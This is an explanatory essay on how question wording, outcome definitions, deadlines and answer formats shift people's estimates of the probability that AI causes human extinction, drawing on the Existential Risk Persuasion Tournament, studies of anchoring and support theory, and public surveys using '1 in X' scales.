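# How question wording and answer format change estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction

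## The disputed numbers and the ways of asking for them

For some years, researchers, forecasters and journalists have tried to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, meaning the death of all or nearly all humans. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so every estimate is someone's judgement, and most people give theirs in answer to a question. The estimates differ enormously. Much of the difference presumably reflects disagreement about AI itself, but some may come from how the questions are asked.

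The best-documented disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 forecasters from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes some of them as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short horizons, and others as domain experts, people who had worked on one of the risks in question. The organisers asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

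Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side. The two groups also did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024), "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," and added that the numbers could be too high or too low. His uncertainty seems reason enough to examine the questions before siding with either group.

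### The 2026 argument over "p(doom)"

Most people see these numbers in a much less precise form. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act according to human goals and values), agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. VandeHei and Allen (2026) presented all three statements as one warning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. But Coxon's deadline is several years earlier than Hubinger's, Marks includes outcomes other than extinction, and only Hubinger gives a probability.

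Hubinger's statement is the most exact of the three, but it still leaves a lot out. The event is clear enough, since "all humans" is, if anything, stricter than the usual "all or nearly all". But ">10%" is only a lower bound, which someone at 11% or at 90% could have written. Hubinger also didn't say whether his figure allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity, in the next ten years. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he considers the risk from present models low, so most of his probability presumably comes from systems that do not exist yet. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of such systems by 2036, and no risk without them, then 10% overall means 20% if they are built. A reader who took the 10% as the conditional figure would understate that risk by half.

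Journalists then changed the claim when they reported it. Maxwell's article changed ">10%" to "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not stated. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described Hubinger as warning that his company believes AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger had written "we" when stating the belief that this could happen, but "I personally" when giving the probability and the ten-year period.

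Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that personal estimates of this risk rest on neither data nor a model, and that the public will nonetheless take them for expert estimates. He is right that no frequency supports them, but none supports the XPT's 0.38% either, which Karger and colleagues call subjective in their title. Unlike someone posting a number on X, the XPT participants followed a procedure, with a fixed event, a date, and rewards for accuracy and for good arguments. Gold accepts that such probabilities help people compare and revise their beliefs. When no data constrain an estimate, the wording of the question probably affects it more.

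These figures are usually called "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but people who use the term disagree about what doom means. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates he collects should therefore not be treated as answers to one question. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%, Elon Musk says around 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, gives no number, saying only that doom is a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust.

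Even one person may give different figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%, and the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes both. The higher figure has no deadline and may cover a wider outcome, which could explain the difference, or he may have changed his mind. By August 2026 his estimate was 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

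In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) thinks exchanging such numbers is a poor way to start a serious conversation. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of superforecasting, who insisted that forecasters name a measurable outcome and a deadline. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make separate forecasts for different losses and dates. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Readers may not trust an AI forecaster on this subject, but they can tell what each number refers to.

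### Outcomes, deadlines and conditions

A billion deaths would fall far short of extinction, but the two are easy to confuse. In the XPT, a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which humanity could recover from. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, and it need not kill anybody. "Existential catastrophe" is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which on most accounts includes disempowerment.

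Writers on the subject often switch between these. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, questioned Marks's parenthesis, asking what exactly is similarly bad to human extinction. He also noted that Hinton's warning on the BBC was about AI dominating humanity, which is a different risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), said at the start that he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Specialists also mix them up. Karger, speaking from memory in the podcast, gave 6% and 1% as the XPT figures for extinction by AI, but those were the medians for extinction from any cause.

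An event cannot be less likely than a narrower event it includes. So a person can consistently give 3% for extinction and 10% for "extinction or disempowerment", but not the reverse. The same rule allows comparisons between some answers to different questions. If everyone dies by 2036, everyone is dead by 2100, so Hubinger's figure, read as unconditional, commits him to more than 10% on the XPT's question. That is over three times the median expert's answer, though the experts gave theirs in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. His figure also commits him to more than 10% for a billion deaths by 2050, where the AI forecasters said under 5%. More careful definitions would not remove this disagreement.

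A question's deadline can affect the estimate as much as the outcome it asks about. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, which adds up to about 54% by 2100. The risk from a developing technology is unlikely to stay constant, but the example gives a rough idea of how ambiguous an estimate can be without a date. A later project by the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. In Karger's account, reported by Rodriguez and Harris, the worried participants put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years, and a cluster of bad outcomes that also included the loss of half the world's population with a large drop in wellbeing, the figures were 40% and 30%, so the 250-fold difference nearly vanished. Both the outcome and the deadline had changed, so these figures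 alone cannot show which change had the larger effect, but Karger thinks the two camps disagree largely about timing.

Adding a condition to a question removes part of the uncertainty from it. Bensinger and colleagues argue that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. A reader could agree and still give a low probability of extinction by 2100, because they doubt that anyone will build superintelligence in time or expect the understanding to improve first.

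### Percentages, odds and log-odds

Unlike those changes, the scale of the answer does not alter what the forecaster has to think about. A probability of 2% is 1 in 50 when written as a "1 in X" figure. Odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 2% is 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. (People often call "1 in 50" odds as well, which makes little difference when the probability is small.) Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, taken here to base 10, so 2% is −1.69. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and each step of one unit up or down multiplies or divides the odds by ten.

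| Percentage | "1 in X" | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 1 in 263 | 1 to 262 | −2.42 |
| 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 to 49 | −1.69 |
| 3% (median domain expert) | 1 in 33 | 1 to 32 | −1.51 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |

Log-odds spread out the probabilities near zero, so 0.1% and 0.001% are close together on a percentage scale but two units apart in log-odds. The same happens near certainty, where Yampolskiy's 99.99%, at +4, is as extreme as 0.01%, at −4. However, a probability of exactly 0 can't be placed on the log-odds scale, and Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 XPT forecasters had given that answer for extinction by AI. Anyone who averages log-odds has to drop those answers or replace them with a small positive number, and the choice can affect the result.

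The gap between 3% and 0.38% is 2.6 percentage points, which makes the two groups seem to broadly agree that AI probably won't cause human extinction. Their disagreement looks larger when expressed as a ratio of about 8, or a difference of 0.91 in base-10 log-odds.

The choice of measure can change which of two disagreements is larger. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction from any cause was 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, and the medians for catastrophe from any cause were 20% and 9%. Karger, comparing ratios, correctly said the groups were closer on catastrophe, where the experts' median was about twice the superforecasters', compared with six times for extinction. In percentage points, they were further apart on catastrophe, by 11 points compared with 5. The Forecasting Research Institute specified that the groups differed most on AI "in percentage point terms".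 This qualification is needed because the groups' ratio on nuclear war was almost the same as on AI, according to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement. The comment gives the medians for extinction by nuclear war as 0.55% and 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4 but a gap of under half a percentage point, less than a fifth of the gap on AI.

The two measures suit different purposes. Percentage points are the natural unit for valuing a reduction in risk, because expected deaths are proportional to them. Gowers reckons that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same calculation, the gap between the two medians represents more than 200 million lives. The ratio is more useful for explaining the gap, because evidence multiplies odds. To get from the superforecasters' figure to the experts', a person would need evidence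 about eight times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. The effect of a question's format on very small probabilities also makes more sense as a multiple, if only because subtracting 2.6 points from 0.38% would give a negative probability. A format that shifted answers eightfold could in principle produce a gap of this size, even though the shift would look small in percentage points.

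A questioner can change either the event being asked about or only the way people give their answer. Moving from "extinction" to "extinction or disempowerment" changes the event, so someone can give a different number for each and be right both times. Moving from percentages to "1 in X" changes only the answer format. Someone who answers 2% on one scale and 1 in 5,000 on the other has given two answers to the same question, and at most one of them can be what they believe. A difference that comes only from the answer format is a format effect.

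The general public's median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was 2% in one answer format and 1 in 30 million in another, which is reason to suspect a large format effect. People disagreed about whether experts are similarly affected from the day the institute published its findings. A commenter under the announcement suggested that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" like a high one, so people with the same opinion would write down very different numbers. Another reader had the opposite intuition. A member of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, expected the XPT's participants to be less susceptible than the public, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. These were all guesses, but both groups in the XPT answered the same questions on the same scale, so a format effect can explain the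 gap between them only if it moved one group more than the other.

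## How people judge and report very small probabilities

Anyone who answers a question about extinction has to form a belief about how likely it is, then express that belief as a number or a tick in a box. Psychologists have studied both steps since the 1970s, mostly with events far more common than extinction. They have found several ways that changing a question can change people's answers about the same event.

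### Anchors

The best-known experiment used an obviously irrelevant number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asking whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was above or below the number it landed on. The participants then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the number's effect on their estimates.

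A number that shifts answers towards it in this way is called an anchor. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Another is that considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Survey respondents may also take the number as a hint. Few people would take a hint from a wheel of fortune, but a researcher who mentions that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 seems to be suggesting what size of answer is sensible. Moving towards such a number doesn't necessarily make an answer less accurate.

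Anchors also affect estimates of the probability of unprecedented disasters. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1989), Scott Plous asked Americans how likely nuclear war with the Soviet Union was. Respondents who first considered whether the probability was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than those who first considered a figure of 90% or more. This is one reason to be cautious about the public's median estimate of a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction by AI, since respondents had just read a list of rare events and their probabilities.

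### Naming the ways an event could happen

Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different answers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

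where s stands for support. Someone who reads "A" spelled out as "A1 or A2" thinks of more evidence, so s(A) goes up and the judged probability goes up with it.

In one study, researchers asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the probability that a randomly chosen death had an unnatural cause at 32%. When students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, the average answers added up to 53%. For natural causes, the single question gave 58% and the parts added up to 73%. The true figures were about 8% for unnatural causes and 92% for natural causes, so listing the causes separately made the first estimate less accurate and the second more accurate. Some students used a frequency format, estimating shares of all deaths instead of the probability for a single death. The effect was smaller for them, with unnatural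 causes at 39% on the single question and 53% in parts.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much this could change a very small probability. It sets the odds of A at s(A)/s(B), so doubling the support for A doubles its odds. A judgement of 0.38% would become about 0.76%. Spelling out the ways humanity might survive would lower the answer instead.

"AI causes human extinction" and "AI causes human extinction through an engineered disease, an automated war or any other means" describe the same event, so a difference between the answers would be a format effect. Leaving out "or any other means" makes the event narrower, so the estimate should fall, but it doesn't always. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the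 United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, so at least one of these averages was wrong. A similar effect may explain why AI researchers in one survey gave a higher median estimate when the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause of extinction.

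The forecasters' result is especially relevant because they were professionals estimating probabilities below 1%, and a plausible story more than tripled their answers. It also suggests why people might answer the same question differently. A specialist who has spent years working out how AI might kill everyone may think of many routes to extinction when reading the word, while a generalist may think of one or two. This could inflate the specialist's estimate, or the generalist could be overlooking real dangers. Support theory predicts the difference between their estimates but not which is more accurate.

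### Dividing up the possibilities

The number of options a question lists also affects people's estimates. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several branches removed, so their "other" category had to cover those causes too. The share assigned to "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%.

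Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), attribute such results to an "ignorance prior", meaning that people start by spreading probability evenly over the options they are given and then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, they found a bias towards an even split both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, also showed it.

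A question's wording can influence answers by suggesting options without listing them. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, in *Partition Priming in Judgment under Uncertainty* (2003), asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Answers leaned towards one half with the first wording, which suggests two possibilities, and towards one seventh with the second, which suggests seven.

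When a respondent considers an event very unlikely, even a slight lean toward an even split across the options can affect the answer more than the respondent's belief does. Suppose, as a simplification, that an answer is a weighted average, with 96% of the weight on the belief and 4% on the even split. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% would answer about 2.1% to a yes-or-no question, but about 0.3% if the same event were one of twenty options.

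Fox and Clemen's finding about knowledge counts against explaining the XPT gap this way. The superforecasters knew less about AI than the experts, which should have pulled their answers further towards 50%, but their answers were lower. Their practice with probabilities may have protected them from this bias.

### Rounding, zeros and "fifty-fifty"

Even a person with a definite belief may not report it exactly. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and his co-authors examined 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament team whose members predicted political events for a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Of these forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of five. About 19% were exactly 0% or 100%.

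Rounding 43% to 40% hardly changes an estimate, but rounding 0.3% to 1% more than triples it, and rounding 0.3% to zero turns a small risk into an impossibility. In *Assessing Small Non-Zero Perceptions of Chance* (2011), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer asked people about their risk of catching swine flu and of dying from it. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% then got a second question with finer options in that range. Fewer people ended up at zero, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes to protecting themselves. So at least some of the people who first answered zero believed there was a small risk but could not express it on the first scale.

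Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer "50" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of not knowing. Such answers are more common when respondents have to supply a number than when they mark a point on a visible scale. They can greatly inflate the average estimate of a small probability. In a survey that Fischhoff and colleagues analysed in 2000, American teenagers put their chance of dying within a year at nearly 20% on average, when the true rate was below 0.1%, and answers of exactly 50% accounted for much of the excess.

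The median is little affected by a few respondents who answer 50% because they have no opinion. If nine people in ten answer 0.1% and the tenth answers 50%, the mean is about 5% but the median is still 0.1%. The median doesn't help when most respondents round in the same direction, as they might if a form accepts only whole percentages.

Verbal categories avoid false precision, but people interpret them differently. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he found encouraging. People can also have trouble translating words into numbers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI but, when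 pressed, put the probability that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. She may have meant 15%, but Karger took her answer as a sign that very intelligent people can lack a feel for small probabilities.

### Ignoring rare events or overweighting them

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and getting 5 pounds for certain. The two have the same expected value, but 72% chose the gamble. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. In both cases people acted as if the rare outcome were more likely than 1 in 1,000. However, Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities, and so either exaggerate them or treat them as zero.

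In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest that people ignore a remote possibility until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. They compare this to a Heisenberg effect, in which measuring something disturbs it. If they are right, any survey about extinction would tend to inflate estimates of the risk just by raising the subject.

The original experiments support that conclusion only indirectly. Kahneman and Tversky told participants the probabilities and observed what they chose. A person can believe that a ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning and still pay too much for it, because the hope of winning is pleasant. To find out whether people also overestimate the probability of rare events, researchers have to ask for estimates and compare them with the true probabilities.

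### Estimates of events with known frequencies

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. To give people a sense of scale, they told some that motor accidents killed 50,000 a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000.

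People ranked the causes fairly well, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. In the group given the motor-accident figure, the average estimate for botulism, a form of food poisoning, was about 180 deaths a year, when the true number was about 2. For diabetes it was about 1,500, when the true number was nearly 39,000. Apart from this pattern, people gave high figures for dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and low ones for less dramatic causes such as asthma. The figure people were given also affected their answers, and the group given the electrocution figure generally gave lower estimates.

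Imprecise memory for frequencies could cause the compression without any bias in favour of rare events. Estimates for a cause that kills two people a year can hardly be too low, while estimates for a very common cause easily can be. With or without such a bias, people will usually overestimate a truly tiny frequency.

An open-ended scale, by contrast, lets people give answers more extreme than their knowledge justifies. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to judge which of two causes of death was more common and give the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1 they were right about 73% of the time, and at a million to 1 about 90%. They gave extreme odds freely, with little to justify them. An answer of 1 in 30 million may therefore be more precise than "less than 1%" without reflecting more knowledge.

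Comparisons between response scales show that the choice of scale affects estimates, but they rarely show which scale is best. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) asked clinicians to judge the probability that psychiatric patients would harm somebody. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered finer distinctions among small values. In a second study, clinicians were told the risk and asked whether to discharge the patient. 
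When the risk was described as "20%", 21% of them refused, compared with 41% when it was described as "20 out of every 100" similar patients, apparently because a frequency makes people picture actual victims.

That second result may help explain why people give lower numbers in a "1 in X" format. If 20 in 100 feels worse than 20%, a mildly worried respondent will give a lower number as a frequency than as a percentage to express the same worry. If so, the difference between formats is an elicitation artifact, because the respondent is equally worried in both. Neither study could check the judgements against what individual patients later did, so the lower answers were not necessarily more accurate.

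### The search for a better format

In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute report, Karger and colleagues proposed training people to forecast rare events in simulated worlds, where the organisers know the true probabilities and participants can practise on ones below 1%. They also wanted an alternative to the usual scoring rule, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% score about 0.00001 and 0.0009, a difference so small that forecasters have little reason to care which they give. A logarithmic rule distinguishes better between small probabilities, and it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens.

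Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, proposed testing whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities contradict each other and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds. The institute also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as death by lightning, because comparing risks may be easier than producing a number.

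Morris says this matters in practice because some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat every estimate of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. A reader, Stan Pinsent, replied under Morris's post that people are probably more likely to write 0.001% when they should write 0.000001% than the reverse, because they seldom think about events as rare as one in a hundred million. He suggested having respondents choose an order of magnitude first and then narrow it down. The million-to-one answers in Fischhoff's experiment suggest that Pinsent's assumption about the direction of errors doesn't hold in every format.

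By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on these questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some formats were producing more accurate forecasts of low-probability events than others, but that the team had data from only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up. He did not say which formats these were. A later post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. The early results therefore give no basis for adjusting the XPT's figures.

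Karger demonstrated the idea on his host, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her estimate to 1 in 70,000. He then said that the answer was around 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was at least twenty times too low, the opposite of the usual error in the causes-of-death study, and using lightning as a reference event brought her much closer. One example proves little, and Karger said that he didn't know whether the method would help on average.

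### How finely superforecasters can judge

The Good Judgment Project offers much stronger evidence that some people use small numbers meaningfully. If a forecaster's choice between 2% and 7% were arbitrary, replacing both with a single value would not reduce accuracy on average. To test this, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few categories, moved every forecast to the middle of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With seven equal categories, for example, every forecast below about 14% became roughly 7%. The table gives the average increase in Brier score, and a higher score means lower accuracy.

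| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentages by which superforecasters' scores worsened are large partly because their scores were so low to begin with (lower is better), and partly because a few questions pull up the averages. On the median question, rounding to seven categories made their scores 10.2% worse. Selection also contributes, since the project chose superforecasters for their accuracy, and people whose confident forecasts usually come true will score worse when those forecasts are moved towards the middle. But a forecaster could also score well just by separating likely events from unlikely ones, and rounding to seven categories would then have made very little difference.

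For forecasts in the lowest probability category, rounding made superforecasters' scores 85.8% worse on average and 32.2% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median. Under logarithmic scoring, it improved both the average and the median, the latter by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters' low probabilities were therefore too low, and rounding them up to 7% helped. Evidently, people who overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death, such as botulism, can also underestimate the probability of unlikely political events, such as a government falling.

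Friedman and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy, skill at making fine distinctions between probabilities did not depend on education, numeracy or thinking style. It was greater among people who had answered more questions, worked in teams or received an hour's training in probability. That fits the view that superforecasters are less prone than the public to format effects. However, the project did not randomly assign response scales, so the analysis cannot show how superforecasters' answers would have changed on a different scale.

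The study by Friedman and colleagues does not show that superforecasters can distinguish between probabilities as small as those in dispute. It estimated how many equal categories each person could use before further precision stopped producing a detectable gain in accuracy, and the average for superforecasters was 11.3. Those categories are about nine percentage points wide, so 0.38% and 3% would fall into the same one. Superforecasters may well be able to judge more finely, because the method was deliberately conservative and equal categories measure precision poorly near zero. But while the study is evidence that they can tell 2% from 10%, it would be a stretch to cite it as evidence that they can tell 0.04% from 0.4%.

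Testing the accuracy of very small probability forecasts takes many questions. If 100 independent events each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance. A hundred well-chosen questions would begin to distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 3% from one who is right to say 0.38%. Distinguishing 1 in a million from 1 in 30 million in the same way would take millions of questions.

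### From lightning deaths to extinction

Karger thinks that before looking up the figure, most people are about as unsure of the risk of death by lightning as of the risk of extinction from AI, so putting a vague belief into numbers may be about as hard for both. But last year's lightning deaths are a good guide to next year's, and nothing comparable exists for extinction. He proposes moving gradually from one kind of question to the other, for instance by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, when past data will still help but technology may have changed the risk.

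Part of the difficulty is that few tests of forecasting cover long periods. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts came on average 76 days before their questions closed, so its superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with fairly quick feedback. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about what would happen over 5, 10 and 25 years, on matters where change is rare. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. So a good short-range record does not guarantee an advantage over specialists on slow and unlikely developments, though even the developments in this study had precedents to learn from.

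Anchors, listed options and rounding probably affect estimates of extinction risk too, because these effects come from how people answer questions and don't depend on the event having a base rate. If anything, they should be stronger for extinction, because people rely more on cues in the question when they know less about the subject.

People in Lichtenstein's study overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The same compression would make most estimates of the probability of extinction by AI too high if the true probability were 1 in 10 million, and too low if it were 30%. No frequency table can show which case applies, so anyone who argues that 3% must be too high because people overestimate rare events is assuming that extinction by AI is improbable.

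Consistency is easier to check than accuracy because it does not require knowing the right answer. Researchers can ask one person the same question in two formats, some time apart, and see whether the answers agree. A forecaster could pass every such test and still be wrong about AI.

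## Public surveys that ask about extinction in different formats

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger said in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode that he at first wondered whether the tournament had taught the institute anything it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

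### The "1 in X" survey

The team then surveyed the same group again with a different form. Karger thought that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that showing them some known probabilities might help. The new form listed ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction by 2100. This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

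The new median for AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller than the old median of 2%. With eight billion people alive, the old median implies 160 million expected deaths and the new one about 270. In base-10 log-odds, the median fell by 5.8 units, more than six times the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

AI's share of the total risk hardly changed, however. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second. The medians for two questions need not come from the same respondents, so individuals may have changed their minds more than this suggests. Still, the group seems to have been fairly consistent about how AI compares with other dangers but very unsure what probability to give any of them.

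Many respondents might have rejected both 2% and 1 in 30 million if they had seen what those answers implied. An American's lifetime risk of dying in a car accident is roughly 1 in 100, so an answer of 2% makes extinction by AI about twice as likely as that. An answer of 1 in 30 million makes it a hundred times less likely than one person's death by lightning.

### Two changes at once

The survey cannot show what caused the fall, because the team changed the scale and added the reference events at the same time. Separating their effects would take four versions of the question, and the institute has reported results for only two.

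| | No reference events | Reference events, some very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | no data |
| "1 in X" | no data | 1 in 30 million |

Either change could plausibly explain the difference. People mostly see "1 in X" figures used for very unlikely things, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for things like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. The scale alone could therefore suggest what size of answer is normal. But the list included a figure of 1 in 10 million, which could have acted as an anchor on any scale because people had probably never thought about a probability that small. People may also have taken being asked the same question twice as a sign that their first answers needed correcting. No group answered in percentages both times, so the size of that effect is unknown too.

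A reader who discussed the result online proposed a replication that would swap which examples appear with which format. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%. The other would see "1 in X" figures only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a death in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give tiny answers if the rare examples caused the fall in estimates, and the second group should if the scale caused it.

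This would be a clear improvement, but common events can also be anchors, and a list that stops at 1 in 100 might keep answers high on any scale. Adding two groups that see no examples, one for each scale, would deal with that problem.

### Anchored, better informed or just saying "very unlikely"

Karger said that the institute's team surveyed the public again without the rarest reference events, and that several respondents simply chose the lowest number left on the list. He didn't say how many did this or what the number was. If the rarest remaining event was death by lightning, someone who always picks the lowest number would have gone from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 300,000, raising their stated estimate more than thirtyfold without changing their mind about AI.

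Karger wasn't sure how to interpret these answers. The respondents could be badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give don't match how often such things happen, or they could be trying to say that they think the risk is very low. The second explanation seems more natural for people who choose the lowest number whatever it is. If so, they use "1 in 10 million" to mean "very unlikely" rather than as a numerical estimate, and any calculation that uses the figure relies on an artifact of how the question was asked.

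Lina Khan's 15% may be the same kind of answer on a different scale, since she described herself as an optimist and the number presumably sounded low to her. Someone with the same attitude who was shown the institute's list might have written 1 in 10 million, which is more than a million times smaller.

This can't be the full explanation, though. At least half of the respondents to the first "1 in X" survey put the risk from AI at 1 in 30 million or less, below the list's figure for becoming president. If that was the rarest event on the list, these respondents weren't just copying the lowest probability. They may have started from it and adjusted downward, as one account of anchoring would predict, or they may have compared the events and decided that extinction by AI was less likely than any of them.

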